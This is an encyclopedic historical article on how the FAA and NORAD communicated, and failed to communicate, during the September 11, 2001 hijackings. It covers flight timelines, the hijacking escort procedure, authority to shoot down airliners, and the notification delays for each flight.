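# FAA–NORAD coordination failures and shootdown authority on September 11, 2001

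## The two agencies, the four flights and the sources

On the morning of September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners over the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, outside Washington. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers attacked the hijackers. The attacks killed almost three thousand people.

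Two organizations shared responsibility for responding to a hijacking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil agency that runs US air traffic control, watched the airliners and talked to their pilots. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint military command of the United States and Canada, had the fighters. Neither could do much about a hijacked plane without the other, and that morning communication between them mostly failed. NORAD had about nine minutes' warning of the first crash and no usable warning of the rest. When permission to shoot down airliners came, it did not reach the fighter pilots over Washington. In *The First 109 Minutes*, the Air Force's history of the attacks, Jones (2011) suggests that communication within and between the FAA and NORAD perhaps mattered most to the air defense, though the speed of the hijackers and the initiative of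 individual controllers also shaped it.

### The 109 minutes

The attack lasted 109 minutes, from the takeover of American Airlines Flight 11 at about 8:14 a.m. Eastern time to the crash of United Airlines Flight 93 at 10:03. The times in the table come from *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the final report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, which published the report in July 2004. A transponder is a device that sends an airliner's identity and altitude to controllers.

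| Flight and route | Takeoff | Takeover | Transponder | Crash | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11, Boston to Los Angeles | 7:59 | 8:14 or just after | Off at 8:21 | 8:46:40 | World Trade Center, North Tower |
| United 175, Boston to Los Angeles | 8:14 | 8:42–8:46 | Code changed at 8:47; stayed on | 9:03:11 | World Trade Center, South Tower |
| American 77, Washington Dulles to Los Angeles | 8:20 | 8:51–8:54 | Off at 8:56 | 9:37:46 | Pentagon |
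| United 93, Newark to San Francisco | 8:42 | 9:28 | Off at 9:41 | 10:03:11 | Capitol or White House; crashed at Shanksville, Pennsylvania |

The four planes carried 265 people, including the hijackers. The hijackers had chosen flights due to leave within 25 minutes of one another, so the first three takeovers came close together. They seized United 175 just before or just after American 11 crashed, and American 77 within eight minutes of that crash. United 93 took off more than 25 minutes late, so its takeover came later, 41 minutes after the first crash. Passengers who called their families learned what had happened in New York before they decided to rush the cockpit.

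Between takeover and crash, the hijackers held American 11 for about 33 minutes, United 175 for 17 to 21, American 77 for 44 to 47 and United 93 for 35. Any interception had to happen within those times, and much of each passed before anyone on the ground had concluded that the flight had been hijacked.

### What the FAA's controllers could see

The law required the FAA to regulate the safety and security of civil aviation. For controllers, that meant keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Many controllers worked in the FAA's 22 regional centers, which handled aircraft en route, while smaller terminal facilities handled traffic near the big airports. The centers belonged to regional offices, which answered to FAA headquarters in Washington. An operations center at headquarters received reports of accidents and hijackings. The Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw the national flow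 of traffic.

The centers often gathered information and made decisions independently. Four of them (Boston, New York, Indianapolis and Cleveland) did most of the monitoring of the hijacked flights, and each had information that the others did not necessarily have. When American 77 disappeared from Indianapolis Center's screens at 8:56, the controller knew nothing of events in New York, where American 11 had hit the North Tower nine minutes earlier. He assumed that American 77 had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure and was gone.

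That was a reasonable guess for the time. Controllers were used to planes that strayed a little, stopped answering the radio for a while or occasionally lost their transponder signal. Losing radio and transponder together was rare, and controllers normally took it to mean a catastrophic breakdown or a crash. They would usually call the pilot, then the airline, then other aircraft nearby, which could take five minutes or more before anyone raised a wider alarm.

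Controllers relied on transponders because their signals identify each aircraft and report its altitude. Every aircraft above 10,000 feet had to transmit one. Primary radar instead sends out pulses from a ground station and picks up their echoes, which show that something is there but not what it is or how high it is flying. Controllers at the regional centers usually kept these echoes off their screens but could change the settings to display them, as they did that morning when the transponders on three of the four flights stopped transmitting.

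The results still varied, and American 77 was the worst case. FAA radars picked up its echo from the moment the transponder stopped, but the echo did not appear on the screens in Indianapolis for 8 minutes and 13 seconds. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes*, the endnotes to its final report, explain that the software's first-choice radar for that area had no primary system, the next in line had poor primary coverage, and the software did not allow the display of primary echoes from the third and fourth. By the time the echo reappeared, at 9:05, the plane had turned around and was east of its last known position. The controller and two managers were looking west and southwest, along the planned route, and the managers did not tell colleagues to turn on their primary echoes and help search. American 77 flew toward Washington undetected for 36 minutes. Controllers at the Dulles terminal facility,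 whom Herndon had alerted, noticed a fast eastbound echo at 9:32, less than six minutes before the plane hit the Pentagon.

When United 93's transponder went off at 9:41, by contrast, the Cleveland controller found the plane on primary radar, checked the echo against sightings by other pilots and followed it as it turned east and then south. He already knew he was dealing with a hijacking and where to look. An airliner with its transponder off could still be tracked, but it was very hard to find for anyone who had lost track of it or was starting from nothing, as NORAD's radar operators were when they searched for American 11.

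United 175's hijackers left the transponder on but changed its code twice within a minute at 8:47. Nobody noticed for about four minutes, because the controller handling the flight was also handling American 11 and was searching for it.

### NORAD and its fourteen alert fighters

NORAD dates from the late 1950s, when the United States and Canada thought Soviet bombers might come over the North Pole. By 2001 it had three regions, covering Alaska, Canada and the continental United States, and the continental region was divided into three sectors. All four flights took off, flew and crashed inside the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), which Colonel Robert Marr commanded from Rome, New York. Marr reported to Major General Larry Arnold at the continental region's headquarters in Panama City, Florida, who reported to General Ralph Eberhart at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado Springs. The radar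 scopes were in Rome, and the operations rooms in Florida and Colorado had no direct radar feed, so the senior officers depended on what NEADS told them.

The force under these officers had been shrinking for forty years. Jones puts it at about 1,200 interceptors in 1960 and about 300 by the mid-1970s, after the Soviet Union came to rely more on missiles than on bombers and the Pentagon needed to cut spending. The end of the Cold War removed most of the remaining reason for the force. In 1993 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Pentagon sharply reduce or eliminate the Air National Guard units dedicated to continental air defense and give the job to general-purpose squadrons. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, agreed the next year.

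By September 2001, NORAD had seven alert sites in the continental United States, down from 26 at the Cold War peak. Alert sites were bases where fighters stood ready around the clock to scramble, or launch at short notice. Each site had two fighters, so fourteen aircraft guarded the airspace of the continental United States. NEADS could call on two of the sites: Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, 153 miles from New York City, and Langley Air Force Base in Hampton, Virginia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* points out that none of the seven sites was in the immediate New York or Washington areas. The military had many other fighters, but they did not belong to NORAD, and their units would have needed time to arm them and find crews.

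Some people in the Pentagon had wanted to close the last alert sites too. Members of the air defense community argued that the mission was still needed because of newer dangers: drug smuggling, terrorists, and the spread of ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction. In practice, the alert crews mostly helped aircraft in distress and inspected unidentified ones. General Richard Myers, who commanded NORAD from 1998 to 2000, later told the Commission that well before the attacks, the decline had made some officers worry about whether NORAD could protect the country.

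NORAD also faced outward, and accounts differ on why. Myers, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs when he testified in 2004, said that the military's posture had been directed at threats from abroad "by law, by policy, and in practice", according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The 9/11 Commission was more critical. It held that NORAD's mission drew no line between internal and external threats, and that the command had come to define its job as external because it had developed to counter the Soviet Union. The US–Canadian agreement in force at the time supports the Commission on this point. It gave NORAD "surveillance and control of the airspace of Canada and the United States", with no restriction to aircraft arriving from elsewhere. But Myers was plainly right about policy and practice. NORAD did rehearse against terrorists using aircraft as weapons, but its planners assumed that the aircraft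 would come from outside the country, which would leave time to identify it and launch fighters. Neither a hijacking half an hour out of Boston nor the written hijacking procedure that NORAD shared with the FAA left that much time.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the detailed evidence about the response comes from the investigation by the 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan panel of ten members created by law in November 2002. A staff group called Team 8, led by the lawyer John Farmer, reconstructed minute by minute what the FAA and NORAD had done. Team 8 presented its findings in June 2004 as Staff Statement No. 17, *Improvising a Homeland Defense*. The final report followed a month later and gave much the same account.

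The team had trouble getting the records. In October 2003 the Commission issued its first subpoena, to the FAA. The agency had said that the panel had all the relevant documents, but the Commission then learned that the FAA had left out tapes, statements and internal assessments, UPI's *9/11 panel issues first subpoena, to FAA* (2003) reported. One commissioner told reporters that some of the missing material concerned how quickly the FAA had alerted the air defenders, according to CBS News' *9/11 Panel Subpoenas FAA*. The Commission subpoenaed NORAD three weeks later. In its *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (2003), it complained of several mistaken assurances that the Defense Department had produced everything. Farmer (2011), in *Prefatory Note to the 2011 Rutgers Law Review Publication*, recalled early testimony that no tapes existed, and a later warning that a technical malfunction would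 prevent the staff from hearing them.

FAA specialists certified the times on their tapes against Coordinated Universal Time, and NEADS stamped its recordings to the Naval Observatory clock, so investigators could place the words of a controller in Boston and an officer at NEADS on one timeline without relying on memory. The 9/11 Commission could not obtain recordings from the NEADS positions that controlled the Otis fighters, however, and only United 93's cockpit voice recorder survived in usable condition. The takeover times for the other three flights are based on unanswered radio calls, changes of course and telephone calls from people on board, so the table gives two of them as ranges.

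Team 8 had also planned to publish the recordings in an "audio monograph" with a linking narrative, but the Commission's term was running out in 2004 and there was no time to declassify it. The National Archives later released the draft and the clips, and the *Rutgers Law Review* published them in 2011 as *The Story of the FAA and NORAD Response*, with Farmer's corrections in brackets. Jones's Air Force history appeared the same year.

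The same team produced the staff statement, the final report and the monograph, and Jones takes most of the timeline from the Commission, so the agreement among these accounts is weak evidence that they are accurate. The underlying recordings and radar data are much stronger evidence. So is a letter of March 2004 in which Eberhart accepted the Commission's timeline as accurate, although that timeline contradicted NORAD officers' public testimony to the Commission ten months earlier.

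One of the crash times, United 93's, has been seriously disputed. A 2002 seismic study put the impact at 10:06:05, almost three minutes after the Commission's time of 10:03:11. The Commission replied that the seismic signal was far too weak to outweigh the flight recorders, radar and air traffic tapes, and one of the study's authors later conceded that the data were not definitive. The later time also conflicts with a report from the crew of a military cargo plane, who described smoke from the crash site on a recorded frequency more than a minute before the earliest impact time consistent with the seismic study.

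The remaining differences are a matter of seconds. The staff statement has United 175 striking the South Tower at 9:03:02, which the final report changed to 9:03:11. For American 11, Jones gives 8:46:25 instead of the official 8:46:40, based on a 2011 message from Miles Kara of Team 8, who placed the impact one to two radar sweeps earlier. Kara may well be right, but only the final report has a complete set of times that its investigators checked against one another, so the times below are from the final report unless otherwise noted. By those times, the military's longest warning of the day was 8 minutes and 48 seconds. Using Jones's time for American 11 shortens it to 8 minutes and 33 seconds.

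## The hijacking procedure in force on September 11

Under the hijacking procedure that the FAA and NORAD shared, the FAA asked the Pentagon for a military escort. The people watching the plane talked to the people controlling the fighters only after the Pentagon approved the request. Two documents held most of the rules. Chapter 7 of the FAA's *Special Military Operations* (1998), or Order 7610.4J, covered the civil side. The FAA updated the order in July 2001, but the escort rules that the 9/11 Commission later described match the 1998 text. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Aircraft Piracy (Hijacking) and Destruction of Derelict Airborne Objects* (2001), an instruction numbered CJCSI 3610.01A and dated June 1, covered the military side.

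### From the controller to the secretary of defense and back

The procedure started with the airline pilot. According to Jones, FAA courses taught controllers to expect the pilot to confirm a hijacking by reporting it over the radio, using a code word such as "trip", or setting the transponder to 7500, which made the word "HIJACK" flash in the flight's data block. The controller would check the code with the pilot and then tell a supervisor.

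From there the request went up through the FAA to the hijack coordinator at headquarters, the only official who was to ask the Pentagon for an escort. The coordinator was the head of the FAA's Office of Civil Aviation Security or a designate. He or she would call the National Military Command Center (NMCC), the Pentagon room that links the president and the secretary of defense to military forces. The table shows the path of the request up to the secretary and of the approval back down.

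| Step | Handoff | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller to supervisor | Confirmation from the pilot |
| 2 | Supervisor to the center's managers | The controller's report |
| 3 | Center to regional operations center | A manager's decision to ask for military help |
| 4 | Regional operations center to FAA headquarters | The center's report |
| 5 | Headquarters operations center to hijack coordinator | The same report |
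| 6 | Hijack coordinator to NMCC | A confirmed hijacking |
| 7 | NMCC to secretary of defense | A check with NORAD that suitable aircraft were available |
| 8 | Secretary of defense to NMCC | The secretary's approval |
| 9 | NMCC to NORAD headquarters | The same approval |
| 10 | NORAD headquarters to continental region | The plane's rough location |
| 11 | Continental region to NEADS | A choice of sector and fighters |
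| 12 | NORAD headquarters to NMCC | The name of the unit with the job |
| 13 | NMCC to hijack coordinator | The unit's identity and location |
| 14 | Hijack coordinator to center | The same details |
| 15 | Center to NEADS | The plane's position, direction, altitude and type, and a suggested flight plan for the fighters |

The procedure required eleven handoffs before NEADS received an order to launch fighters, and another four before the FAA center tracking the plane was supposed to discuss it with NEADS. If each handoff took two minutes, the launch order alone would take 22 minutes, longer than the hijackers held United 175. At a public hearing in June 2004, 9/11 Commission staff showed the commissioners a diagram of the process and called it "that complicated chart".

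The rules left some room for shortcuts. A separate FAA order on emergencies let controllers call on the military's radar and emergency services when they thought it necessary, as Jones notes. Under the foreword to *Special Military Operations*, staff were to "exercise their best judgment" where no procedure fitted. Most centers also had a civilian employee who dealt with NORAD on matters such as training exercises, according to the 9/11 Commission. Boston Center bypassed the prescribed chain on September 11 when it telephoned NEADS directly, but neither document appears to have forbidden the call.

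### A covert escort five miles behind

The escort was to track the hijacked plane, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue in an emergency. The FAA did not want the hijackers to know about it, so controllers were to bring the fighter up from the rear to a point five miles directly behind the airliner, at the same altitude, speed and heading, where nobody aboard would see it. They had to speak to the fighter pilot on a frequency the hijackers could not overhear.

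If the airliner descended to land at an American airport, the fighter was to stay out of the airspace handled by the airport's approach controllers, hold at a set altitude and wait for instructions. This makes sense for a plane that is about to land. But a controller would have had trouble telling a descent toward a runway from a descent toward a building, and a fighter that obeyed the rule would have stopped following the airliner as it neared its target.

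The order also put FAA controllers in charge of guiding the fighter wherever FAA radar covered the hijacked plane. Their training was in keeping aircraft apart. Jones found that they had practised alerting the military to a hijacking but apparently never guiding an intercept. Jones also found that one veteran controller who thought he could have guided a fighter credited his earlier service in the Air Force.

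Neither document includes a step for stopping the hijacked plane, but both use the word "intercept" for catching up with it. The 9/11 Commission's statement that the procedure "did not contemplate an intercept" is therefore a little too strong.

### What commanders could do without asking

At the NMCC, the deputy director for operations was to receive the request, ask NORAD about available aircraft and forward everything to the secretary of defense. The secretary's decision fell under *Military Assistance to Civil Authorities* (1997), Department of Defense Directive 3025.15, a general policy that also covered civil disturbances and natural disasters. Officials were to judge each request on its legality, the potential for lethal force, the risk to military personnel, the cost, its suitability for the department and its effect on readiness. Read literally, the directive required other federal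 agencies to apply in writing and either name the funds that would pay for the help or justify not paying. The FAA's order asked only for "direct contact" with the NMCC, and the Pentagon presumably would not have delayed an escort for the paperwork, but the directive was designed for slower requests.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff exempted "immediate responses" from needing the secretary's approval and referred readers to the directive for the term's meaning. The Department of Defense defined these as any immediate action by a commander "to save lives, prevent human suffering, or mitigate great property damage" in imminently serious conditions. A civil authority could ask the nearest commander orally, and the commander could act at once, report up the chain of command as soon as practical, and get the request in writing afterwards.

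On a plain reading, this covered an FAA center asking NEADS to launch fighters after a hijacked plane. It is much more doubtful that it covered shooting. The directive reserved all responses to terrorism, and any support that would result in the use of lethal force, for the secretary. The same paragraph adds that nothing in the directive prevents a commander from using "immediate emergency response authority", which might support an argument that a commander could authorize shooting. But the instruction on hijackings separately restricted the use of weapons, with no exception for emergencies. Military personnel could intercept, watch, transport and communicate, but could not search, seize or arrest anyone, or use military aircraft "as platforms for gunfire" against suspected hijackers.

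That restriction was almost thirty years old. The U.S. Army's *Aircraft Piracy Emergencies* (1972) has it in nearly the same words and gives the legal background. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids the Army and the Air Force to enforce the law, so soldiers could support the police in a hijacking but could not take part in the arrest. The Army offered helicopters, flares and parachutes, and it could fly police officers to the scene, but only those officers were to subdue the hijackers. The rules seem to have been written for soldiers firing at men on or near a plane, and they do not discuss a fighter destroying an airliner with everyone on board.

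No one added such a discussion later. The "destruction" in the title of the Joint Chiefs' instruction refers to unmanned objects, such as runaway balloons, large kites, rockets and drones, and destroying even these normally required the secretary of defense's approval. For airliners, the 9/11 Commission reports, there was only an understanding before the attacks that a shootdown order would have to come from the president or the secretary. Neither document describes how that order would reach a pilot.

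### Whether the June 2001 revision tied commanders' hands

The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the revised instruction just over three months before the attacks. They listed four changes: they added unmanned vehicles to the derelict objects, replaced an enclosure on the relevant statutes with entries in the reference list, changed the name of NORAD's US element to "NORAD" in various places, and added the FAA's Order 7610.4J as a reference. The text does not support the claim, prompted by the timing, that the revision newly restricted commanders by sending requests for help to the secretary of defense.

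A summary of changes can leave things out, so comparing the 2001 version with the earlier one is more reliable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1997 instruction of the same title, which is available in an unofficial copy, already required "all requests or proposals" for military help to go to the secretary. It barred gunfire against hijackers in the same words as the 2001 version. It also exempted immediate responses, though only in a paragraph on responsibilities. The 2001 version repeated the exemption in the main policy paragraph, which if anything made it easier for a commander to find.

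The summary omitted some changes. For example, under the 1997 text, pilots were to approach without being seen and stay well behind. The 2001 text dropped that passage and drew on the FAA's escort rules instead. None of the omitted changes took a power away from commanders.

The decision to approve military help in a hijacking had moved up to the secretary of defense before September 11. Under the 1972 rules, the Defense Department's general counsel normally made it. In urgent cases the NMCC's deputy director could approve help alone and report afterwards, according to the U.S. Army. The 1997 directive cancelled the memorandum behind those rules. The 1997 instruction also replaced a 1992 memorandum on hijacked civil aircraft, so the secretary may have taken over the decision some years before 1997. The change was a loss, because an officer already on duty in the NMCC could no longer approve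 an escort without finding someone else.

### Three assumptions and one successful test

According to the 9/11 Commission, the procedure assumed that the hijacked plane would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a missile. The documents reflect these assumptions. The FAA's order relied on the 7500 code for tracking, and the Joint Chiefs' instruction had a paragraph on what the escort should do if the hijackers were heading for Cuba. The Commission concluded that the procedure was "unsuited in every respect" to the attacks.

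The procedure had suited a hijacking eight years earlier quite well. On February 11, 1993, Nebiu Demeke, a twenty-year-old Ethiopian, seized Lufthansa Flight 592 over Austria with a starter's pistol that looked like a semiautomatic. The Airbus had left Frankfurt for Cairo and Addis Ababa with 94 passengers and 10 crew. Demeke made the pilot refuel in Hanover and fly to New York. This was the last hijacking before September 11 in which FAA controllers and managers worked with the military. Jones reconstructs the response in some detail.

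NEADS learned of the hijacking when its commander saw a news broadcast. Robert Marr, who then worked in the sector's operations section and would command the sector in 2001, told FAA representatives to send a request for military help up their chain and warned his own superiors to expect one. The White House at first opposed using NEADS, but called back several hours later and agreed. Two F-15s from Otis and two F-16s from Atlantic City took off. The Otis pilots met the airliner off eastern Canada, stayed out of sight about ten miles behind it, and closed to about five miles as it neared Kennedy airport. Demeke surrendered peacefully to the FBI eleven and a half hours after the hijacking began.

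All three assumptions held during that hijacking: the pilot stayed at the controls, the flight lasted long enough for the White House to change its mind, and the hijacker wanted to live. Marr recalled, however, that it took "over six hours" to get the first fighter behind the plane, more than three times as long as the whole September 11 attack. The government made only minor revisions to the procedure in the following years.

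The assumptions were reasonable for the usual hijacking, but less so as the only case the procedure covered, because the FAA had also considered suicide hijackings. In the spring of 2001, its security office sent airlines and airports a CD-ROM briefing that mentioned them. The briefing reported no indication that any group was planning one, but said that a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably choose a domestic flight. Jones also quotes the commander of a base that launched fighters on September 11, who remembered a standing joke that the real purpose of an escort was "plotting the wreckage".

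### What the exercises had rehearsed

NEADS had practised for hijackings like Lufthansa 592 every week, according to Master Sergeant Joe McCain, who was on duty for both that hijacking and September 11. He called the Lufthansa case a "very easy scenario". Larger NORAD exercises generally included a hijacking too, but only on paper, as Miles Kara of the Commission's staff explains in *9-11: Training, Exercises, and War Games* (2009). The exercise team at NEADS played the part of the higher headquarters, so these drills did not show how long a real request would take to go up to the secretary of defense and back.

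NORAD saw cruise missiles as the main threat. The 9/11 Commission found that planners of NORAD's exercises against terrorists in aircraft had no actual intelligence to draw on and worried mostly about the delivery of weapons of mass destruction. FAA training never presented controllers with a suicide hijacking. Jones could not establish whether the training had ever included a hijacking drill with NORAD.

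### Whether Vigilant Guardian slowed the response

On September 11, NEADS was several days into Vigilant Guardian, a NORAD command-post exercise in which staff respond to simulated events from their desks and no pilots take part. Some people have suspected that the exercise delayed the response, and it did cause brief confusion. When Boston Center called about American 11, NEADS first asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". According to a second-hand account in a reader's comment beneath Kara's essay, Major Kevin Nasypany, who ran the operations floor and had helped design the exercise, said aloud that the hijacking was not supposed to happen for another hour. The comment also says that Marr thought the news was an interesting start to the exercise, even after a colleague said it was real.

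Kara argues that the confusion lasted seconds, because the caller from Boston answered at once that this was not an exercise. The times mostly support him. The call reached NEADS at 8:37:52, and in Jones's timeline NEADS ordered the Otis pilots to battle stations at 8:41:32. Any delay the exercise caused before that order was therefore under four minutes, and probably much less, since the staff also had to take down the report and pass it to Marr. The exercise may also have saved some time, because key staff were already at their posts throughout NORAD and the NEADS command room was fully staffed.

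The tapes from the operations floor are better evidence than people's memories of what they thought. Kara reviewed them for a draft postscript, *9-11: Exercise Vigilant Guardian*, and found no exercise events under way when the attack began. The exercise's planned hours did not start until 10:00, although the actual start varied. The exercise did intrude once, at about 9:30, when simulated radar tracks apparently began to appear on the scopes. At 9:30:16 a voice that Kara takes to be Nasypany's ordered the staff to "turn the sim switches off", and nine seconds later the order was announced to everyone tracking aircraft.

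American 77 was then about seven minutes from the Pentagon, but NEADS did not yet know that the flight was missing, so the brief interruption from the false tracks can hardly have kept NEADS from finding it. Kara helped produce the Commission's account and has an interest in defending it, but on this point he relies on timed recordings that he published for others to check. NORAD called NEADS to end the exercise at about 10:11, eight minutes after the last of the four planes had crashed.

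## How long the FAA took to tell the military

On September 11 the written hijacking procedure broke down at the sixth of its fifteen handoffs. Nobody at FAA headquarters called the Pentagon to ask for fighters for any of the four flights. NEADS got its information from telephone calls with individual FAA centers, and in one case it learned that an airliner was missing only because its staff had called about something else.

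Jones measures two intervals for each flight. The notification delay runs from when the FAA believed the flight was in distress to when it first notified NEADS. The warning time runs from that notification to the crash.

| Flight | FAA believed it was in distress | First word to NEADS | Notification delay | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:37:52 | 12 min 52 s | 8 min 33 s |
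| United 175 | 8:53–8:55 | 9:03 | 8–10 min | 11 s |
| American 77 | 8:56–9:00 | 9:34, as missing | 34–38 min | 3 min 46 s |
| United 93 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 33 min | minus 3 min 49 s |

Only the American 11 call is timed to the second. For the other three flights, Jones compares a call timed to the minute with a crash timed to the second. The eleven-second figure for United 175 therefore shows little more than that NEADS heard about the flight as it hit the tower, as the 9/11 Commission describes it. The minus sign for United 93 means NEADS first heard of the plane after it had crashed.

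### American 11: Boston Center finds its own way to NEADS

At about 8:14, Peter Zalewski, the Boston Center controller handling American 11, told the pilots to climb and got no answer. He spent the next ten minutes dealing with what looked like a radio failure. According to Jones, he checked his own equipment, tried the emergency frequency and the previous sector's frequency, and tried to reach the plane through American Airlines. When the transponder went off at 8:21, he told his supervisor that something was seriously wrong. Neither man suspected a hijacking, and the supervisor told Zalewski to follow the usual steps for an aircraft without a radio.

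The FAA recognized the first hijacking early because a hijacker pressed the wrong button. At 8:24:38 the hijacker, probably Mohamed Atta, tried to speak to the passengers but broadcast to air traffic control instead. Zalewski could not make out the opening words, "We have some planes", but a second message seconds later, ordering everyone to stay still, convinced him. Terry Biggio, the manager in charge at Boston Center, later doubted that his staff would have recognized a hijacking without those messages, even with the radio silent, the transponder off and the plane off course.

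Between 8:25 and 8:32, Boston's managers followed procedure and reported the hijacking to the FAA's New England regional office and the Command Center in Herndon, and Herndon told the operations center at headquarters. The duty officer there replied that security staff were already discussing the hijacking with the regional office. Headquarters did not pass the report to the Pentagon's command center, the NMCC, which learned of the hijacking at about 9:00, when one of its officers called the FAA for information after the crash in New York. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA, and her acting deputy, Monte Belger, had not heard of a confirmed hijacking before they saw on television that a plane had crashed.

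One possible reason is that nobody at headquarters thought it was their job to call the Pentagon. In *Correspondent's Corner*, Kara compares what two FAA officials told the Commission. Osmus identified Lee Longmire as the acting hijack coordinator that morning. Longmire said he was running the operations center and coordinating the FAA's response to a hijacking, but his account does not make clear whether he knew he was the hijack coordinator. Kara adds that nobody had needed a coordinator for nearly a decade and that headquarters had no working link to the Defense Department. These recollections don't establish what Longmire was thinking at 8:32, but they are consistent with his not calling the Pentagon.

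Boston Center sought military help without waiting for FAA headquarters. At 8:34 Daniel Bueno, who supervised the center's traffic management unit, called an FAA facility at Otis, the Cape Cod base with the alert fighters. He remembered a launch from there in the early 1980s and asked for jets to "go tail" American 11. Under an FAA agreement the request should have gone to NEADS, and Otis could not launch without a NEADS order. The center also tried Atlantic City, unaware that the military had closed the alert site there. At 8:37:52 Bueno's colleague Joseph Cooper reached NEADS.

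Bueno's call to the Cape still helped, because the staff there alerted Otis and the two fighter pilots began putting on their flight gear before NEADS ordered them to battle stations. Jones describes their squadron commander standing with one telephone connected to the FAA and another to NEADS, "trying to get them to talk to each other."

Cooper told NEADS that a hijacked plane was heading for New York and asked for fighters. The plane was no longer transmitting a transponder code, so NEADS needed a latitude and longitude to pick it out from the other echoes on its screens. Cooper had to find them, and some of the warning time in the table passed before NEADS could begin a useful search.

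The FAA also had a reason to call NEADS earlier, because NEADS could measure the altitude of a plane without a transponder and the FAA's controllers could not. Colin Scoggins, Boston Center's military specialist, knew this, but most of his colleagues did not, and neither did the head of quality assurance at New York Center. Controllers instead asked other airline pilots to look for American 11 and estimate its altitude. If they had known what NEADS could do, they might have called it soon after 8:21, before anyone suspected a hijacking.

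Beliefs about hijackings probably added to the delay. Many people at Boston Center thought the captain was still flying and secretly holding down his microphone button so that controllers could hear the threats. They expected the plane to land at Kennedy airport or head for Cuba, so they had less reason to worry about taking a few minutes to find the right telephone number.

### United 175: one controller and two hijacked planes

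The pilots of United 175 heard Atta's broadcast as they climbed out of Boston. They were on the same frequency as American 11, so they waited more than fifteen minutes to report it, until they had entered New York Center's airspace and the hijackers could not overhear them. They told the controller there, David Bottiglia, at about 8:42, and hijackers attacked their own plane within four minutes.

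Bottiglia was also tracking American 11. Its echo disappeared from his screen at 8:46:31, and 17 seconds later someone in United 175's cockpit changed the transponder code. According to the chapter on United 175 in the monograph by Farmer, Azzarello and colleagues, *5.1 FAA Awareness*, the center's computers did not match the new code to the flight, so its label on the screen was no longer linked to the live radar return. Bottiglia noticed the change at 8:51. He first took it for a human or mechanical error and asked the crew to reset the code. When he saw that the altitude had changed as well, he became alarmed, and at 8:53 he told another controller that they might have a hijacking.

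Others at New York Center were concentrating on American 11. At 8:48, more than a minute after the plane had crashed, one of the center's managers reported on a conference call with Herndon, "We're watching the airplane."

Two people outside the FAA soon knew more about United 175 than its controllers did. At 8:52 a flight attendant told a United office in San Francisco that hijackers had killed both pilots, and a passenger, Peter Hanson, phoned his father about the hijacking. His father called the police in Easton, Connecticut. The Commission does not say that either report reached New York Center before the crash.

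At about 8:55 the controller in charge told a manager that she believed United 175 had also been hijacked. Michael McCormick, the center's manager, later said he tried more than once to tell the FAA's Eastern Region. A staff member there answered that the regional managers were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11, and "refused to be disturbed", in the monograph's words. The account of these attempts relies on McCormick, who had an interest in showing that he tried, though he had also given the FAA a written statement within weeks of the attacks.

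Between 9:01 and 9:02, a manager at New York Center told Herndon that the situation was "escalating big, big time" and that the center needed the military. As far as the Commission could establish, neither Herndon nor headquarters received any other notice of a second hijacking before the second crash. New York Center called NEADS directly at 9:03.

New York Center could have called the military about United 175 several minutes earlier, because it already had the number. Kara's *9-11: Audio Clips of Interest* gives the timing of a call in which the center's military desk asked NEADS whom the center's managers should contact for fighters. The caller began dialing at 8:49:06, finished dialing 28 seconds later, and hung up at 8:50:33 with a number and the name of the right desk. The managers wanted the fighters for American 11, which had crashed almost four minutes before the call ended. A few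 minutes later, when they concluded that United 175 had also been hijacked, they tried the region and Herndon before calling that desk.

Kara uses the call to show how long even a short exchange takes. The call lasted a minute and a half, and United 175 had only eight to ten minutes left when the center began to suspect a hijacking. Three or four such calls in a row would have used up most of that time.

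### American 77: a hijacking reported as a crash

Someone in American 77's cockpit told the passengers about the hijacking over the intercom. The hijackers never broadcast by mistake over the radio, so nobody on the ground heard the announcement. John Thomas, the controller at Indianapolis Center, heard nothing from the plane and had no transponder signal and, at first, no radar echo. He and his colleagues concluded that it had crashed.

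The controllers responded sensibly to what they thought was a crash. They cleared other traffic from the flight's planned route to the west and repeatedly asked the airline whether it had heard from the crew. At 9:08 the center asked an Air Force rescue unit at Langley Air Force Base to look for wreckage, and it contacted the West Virginia State Police. At 9:09 it reported a possible accident to the FAA's regional operations center in Chicago, which took another 15 minutes to tell FAA headquarters.

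The Air Force's rescue staff were asked to search for American 77 at 9:08. Both the Commission and the monograph's chapter on the flight, *6.1 FAA Awareness*, call a conversation at 9:34 the military's first notice that the plane was missing. That is true of NEADS, but not of the rescue staff. They were at the same base as the two alert fighters that NEADS put on battle stations at 9:09, but the report they received described a crash, so they had no obvious reason to pass it to anyone in air defense.

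The FAA learned indirectly that American 77 might have been hijacked. At about 9:16, while Herndon was asking American Airlines about American 11, an airline representative mentioned that American 77 was lost. The airline had suspected a hijacking since shortly before 9:10, and a passenger, Renee May, had called her mother at 9:12 and asked her to alert American. Herndon then called Indianapolis, where by 9:20 the staff had learned of the other hijackings and begun to doubt that American 77 had crashed. By 9:21 Herndon and some other FAA facilities were searching for the plane, and at 9:25 Herndon told FAA headquarters.

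The 34 to 38 minutes in the table therefore cover two problems. Until about 9:20, Indianapolis Center did not know it had a hijacking to report. For the next 13 minutes or so, people at Herndon and elsewhere in the FAA feared a hijacking but did not tell NEADS. This second delay was about as long as the one for American 11 but is harder to excuse, because two airliners had already hit the World Trade Center. Even when controllers at Dulles spotted a fast radar target heading east at 9:32, FAA staff warned the Secret Service but not NEADS.

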